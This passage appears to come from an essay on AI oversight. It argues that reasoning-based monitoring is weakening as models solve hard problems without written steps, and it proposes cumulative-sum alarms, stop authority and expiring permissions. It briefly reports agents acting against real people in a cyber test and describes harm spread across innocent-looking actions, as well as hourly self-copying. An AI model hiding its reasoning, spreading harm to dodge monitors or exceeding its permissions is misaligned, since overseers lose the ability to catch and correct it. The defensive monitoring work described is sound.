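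Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report from December, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

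AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The paper examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, and it calls both measures imperfect.

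If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what agents do. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. But slow and scattered harm often consists of actions that look innocent one at a time. Inventories and cumulative sums will therefore probably become more important, because they can show an incriminating total even when no single action is suspicious and no agent has written down its intentions.

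The decline in monitoring could go unnoticed. AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. They could track some with tests like the mathematics one, where the figure rose from six minutes to 40, almost three doublings. A developer that recorded this figure for every new model could see how quickly it was rising before relying on written reasoning for another year.

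### Alarms that people can answer

An alarm is useful only if somebody has time to investigate it. Suppose a company tracks ten quantities for each of 1,200 agents, or 12,000 in all. If each quantity produces a false alarm every 465 days, staff will face about 26 false alarms a day.

Raising the cumulative sum's limit, h, greatly reduces the number of false alarms without slowing detection much. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 8 lengthens the average time between false alarms on each chart from 465 days to more than 9,000. The company would then have one or two false alarms a day instead of 26, and a one-σ shift would take about 16 days to detect instead of 10. The six extra days matter little for permissions that build up over a year, but even one day is far too long for a model that copies itself every hour.

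Urgent alarms should go to someone with the authority to stop the activity. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after its own agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming. Staff also need a rule about when to stop a run. OpenAI's on-call staff may have lacked one on June 27.

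A slow increase in agents' permissions doesn't justify waking anyone at night, but without a deadline it can stay on a list of minor problems for months. One solution is to make permissions expire unless someone renews them. If a company grants its agents 100 permissions a month and each lasts six months, they can never hold more than 600 at once without a renewal, even if nobody responds to the alarms.

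People might still renew every permission without looking, as they sometimes do with an agent's requests for approval. The company can check for this by recording how many renewals people refuse and by occasionally including a permission that the agent plainly no longer needs. If people renew that one too, they are probably not looking.
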